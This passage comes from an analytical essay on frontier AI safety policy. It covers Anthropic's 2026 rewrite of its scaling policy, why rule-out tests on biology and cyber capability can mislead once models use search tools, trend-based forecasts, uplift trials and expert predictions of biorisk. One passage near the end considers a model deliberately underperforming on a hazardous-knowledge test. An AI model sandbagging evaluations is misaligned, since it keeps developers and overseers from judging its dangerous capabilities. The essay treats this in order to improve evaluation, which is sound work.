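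Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial that the company supported did not settle the question.

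An outside assessment by SecureBio in 2026 had the same difficulty. An unreleased model outscored every expert on the knowledge tests. On tasks that required biological software, the model's results were strong but less conclusive, and it did not surpass other leading models.

The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitment to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to carrying out the recommendations on its own. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about such limits to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

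Ambiguity has made Anthropic more cautious about the lower threshold in one respect. It now applies the matching safeguards even to a small model like Haiku 5.5, whereas a year earlier it used tests to argue that Sonnet 4 did not need them. The same problem now arises at the higher threshold, where the decision still depends on ruling an ability out.

### A task that needs ten facts

The earlier example of a task that needs ten facts shows how far a rule-out test can mislead. The model has a 30 percent chance of containing each fact, and search supplies 80 percent of the facts it lacks. Search therefore raises the chance of having each fact to 86 percent, and the chance of having all ten from about 6 in a million to 22 percent.

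Suppose the developer rules out danger for any model that scores below 60 percent on a closed-book test with four options per question. This model would score about 48 percent, because it knows 30 percent of the answers and correctly guesses a quarter of the rest. That is well below the threshold, so the developer may never run the tests with tools, even though the model's users can get everything the task requires more than one time in five.

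The risk is higher if the user already knows some of the facts. A biology graduate who knows five of the ten needs the model only for the other five. The chance of getting all five is 0.2 percent if the model relies on memory and 47 percent if it can search.

Adding a safety margin to the limit on the closed-book score does little good. If the developer accepted only models that know at most 10 percent of the facts, a model at that limit could still supply all ten with search 14 percent of the time. For a model that knew none of them, the figure would be 11 percent (0.8¹⁰), so no limit on the closed-book score can bring the risk below that.

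The developer can instead set the limit on the score with tools. If T is the highest acceptable chance of having every fact and n is the number of facts, then

limit on the score with tools = T^(1/n)

A developer that would accept a 5 percent chance has to set the limit at 0.05^(1/10), or 74 percent. The formula needs a value for T, and developers rarely give one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

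Tools also improve after a model's release. Suppose the search tool at release is poor, and the model finds and uses only half of the facts it lacks. It would then have 65 percent of the facts and a 1.3 percent chance of having all ten, well below the 5 percent that the developer accepts. If a better search tool lets the model find and use 80 percent of the missing facts, the chance rises to 22 percent with no change to the weights. No safety margin at release could have allowed for this upgrade, because a tool that supplies that much takes even a model that knows none of the facts over the limit of 74 percent. A margin does work for smaller upgrades. If the new tool supplied 60 percent of the missing facts, lowering the limit at release to 67 percent would have been enough.

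An open-book test helps to show whether a margin can be enough, because it measures what the model would do with a perfect search. If the model uses 95 percent of the facts that testers put in front of it, then no improvement in search can raise its score above

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.95) = 0.965

At that level, the model would have all ten facts 70 percent of the time. A developer that learned this before release would know that a good result with today's search tool could not last. If the model used only 60 percent of the supplied facts, it would have all ten only 4 percent of the time even with perfect search (0.72¹⁰). The developer could then worry less about search upgrades until it improved the model itself.

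The remaining protection is to test again whenever the tools change. Anthropic's 2024 rules came close to requiring this when they counted improvements made after training. Anthropic's current policy requires a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model, but the company would cover a new tool for an existing model only in its next regular report, which may be months away. Requiring the open-book and with-tools tests after each major tool upgrade would avoid that delay with little extra work, since both tests can be automated.

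### Trends and early signs

A developer needs forecasts as well as thresholds because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Several forecasting methods do not use the training corpus.

The simplest is to extend a trend across models. If an ability doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a threshold is

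months to threshold = d × log₂(threshold / present level)

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At that rate, task length doubles every 7.6 months or less. A developer that had set its threshold at eight-hour tasks, four doublings away, would have expected to reach it in about 30 months. With the 4.7-month doubling time that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for security tasks, the forecast would be 19 months, so a difference of about three months in the doubling time moves the date by nearly a year.

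Forecasts based on trends also miss sudden jumps in ability. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, and perhaps as many as 13. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a 7-month lead is a factor of 2.8 and a 13-month lead is a factor of 6.8. A developer whose margin had to cover the larger jump would have needed to act when its models were at about a seventh of the threshold. That margin is close to the factor of six that Anthropic gave up, although Anthropic's applied to computation rather than ability.

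Another weakness of score trends is that they end when models have no questions left to get right. By the time of the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic considered VCT exhausted as a test because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average, so the trend in VCT scores could give no further warning.

A developer can get a different kind of early sign by briefly fine-tuning its current model on a safe version of the hazardous task and watching how quickly the score rises. If 500 examples raise the score from near zero to a good level, the model probably already had most of the necessary skills, and a slightly better model may succeed without any examples. If 50,000 examples barely help, the model lacks something important. The results on combining skills support this approach, because models that already had the separate skills, and occasionally solved the whole problem, gained most from further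 training.

The developer cannot use this method to predict exactly when the next model will cross a threshold, because the examples may have taught the model the task from scratch, and the next model may differ from the current one in ways that matter more than the examples did. When Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from different stages of training, some did better in biology and others in cyber attack or independent work. The company therefore gave its decision-makers the best score any version achieved. This is a sensible precaution for anyone forecasting from an early version.

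### Predicting uplift from test scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose an equation that would predict uplift from a model's benchmark scores. This would be more direct, since most biological thresholds concern uplift. But their review of earlier studies lists only nine measured values of uplift, from five studies, for tasks ranging from planning an attack to reconstructing a virus. An equation with nine adjustable numbers could match all nine values exactly and still be unable to predict new ones.

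Uplift values also differ for the same model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 2.1 in the first trial of planning how to acquire a weapon. The figure became 1.5 when Deloitte updated its marking scheme, and it was 1.3 on a task about reconstructing a virus. Opus 4 scored 2.5 and 1.8 on the same two kinds of task. A model's benchmark scores do not change with the marking scheme, so an equation that uses only those scores would give a single uplift value for Sonnet 3.7 and could not match all three trial results.

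The equation might still work for a single kind of task with a fixed marking scheme. Opus 4 gave more uplift than Sonnet 3.7 in both sets of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave slightly more than Opus 4 on the virus task, so better models tended to help more. A forecaster could use the equation to rank new models and decide which need a trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest a stricter standard for the trials themselves. When a study finds no significant difference, the researchers should test whether the uplift is reliably below a limit they set in advance. A rule-out decision needs this evidence, but small trials seldom provide it, because results from ten people are compatible with a wide range of values on both sides of the limit.

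### What experts expected

Developers can also ask subject experts for forecasts. For its 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

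An annual risk of 0.3 percent means about a 3 percent chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, while an annual risk of 1.5 percent means about a 14 percent chance.

Most of the experts did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *AI and Biological Risk*, a review of company tests, lists o3 as the strongest model on VCT, where it outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own areas. Most of the experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about an ability they thought would help raise the risk fivefold. Their estimate of 0.3 percent for 2028 presumably rested partly on their belief that models would still lack this ability, so it was probably too low by their own reasoning.

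The 1.5 percent figure may still have been wrong. The experts gave it for a combination of abilities, and they may have assumed that a model able to pass the test could also guide a novice through the work. The later laboratory trial with 153 novices casts doubt on that assumption. Its organisers had planned for models to roughly double the share of people who completed the core tasks, but they found no significant difference. Specialists seem to have underestimated how soon models would pass tests, while the trial's organisers overestimated how much such models would help novices.

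Separating those two questions would help anyone who uses expert judgement to set a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute took a step towards this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the same laboratory trial. They predicted the trial's results and recorded how different results would change their estimates of the risk of an epidemic. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, as people often do when a model lands near a threshold.

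### Where the corpus still improves a forecast

Searching the training corpus is the only one of these methods that a developer can use before training anything, when plans are easiest to change. The results are also useful later, because they affect how much the developer should trust a low score.

Suppose that a model which knows a hazardous subject has a 10 percent chance of getting a low score anyway, because it refuses, formats its answers badly or deliberately underperforms. A model that does not know the subject gets a low score 95 percent of the time. If the developer left the subject in the corpus, it might start with an 80 percent expectation that the model knows it. After a low score, Bayes' rule gives

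(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

Even after the low score, there is still a 30 percent chance that the model knows the subject, so the developer should look for a fault in the test. If a good filter had lowered the initial probability to 5 percent, the same score would leave only a 0.6 percent chance. The developer can therefore rely on a low score much more when the corpus gives an independent reason to expect one.

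The training corpus can also help a developer correct for misleadingly high scores. Some of the tests that Anthropic used to rule out the next level, ASL-4, were meant to measure how well a model could analyse an unfamiliar pathogen with biological software. Models could score very highly on some of them by finding the answer in the scientific literature or recalling it from pretraining. A developer could search its corpus for the answers and drop any questions whose answers it found, to better measure the ability to do new work.

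How thoroughly to search the training corpus depends on how much of what the model lacks its tools can supply. In the example of the ten facts, the search tool supplied 80 percent of what the model lacked, so an error of 10 points in the estimate of its memory changes the share of facts available by only 2 points. If the tool supplied 20 percent, the same error would change the share by 8 points. The corpus is therefore most informative about facts that are hard to find or work out, such as unpublished measurements of viruses, and about systems that the developer has cut off from the open internet. For cyber attack, a list of the tasks in post-training would probably be more useful to a forecaster than any count of documents.
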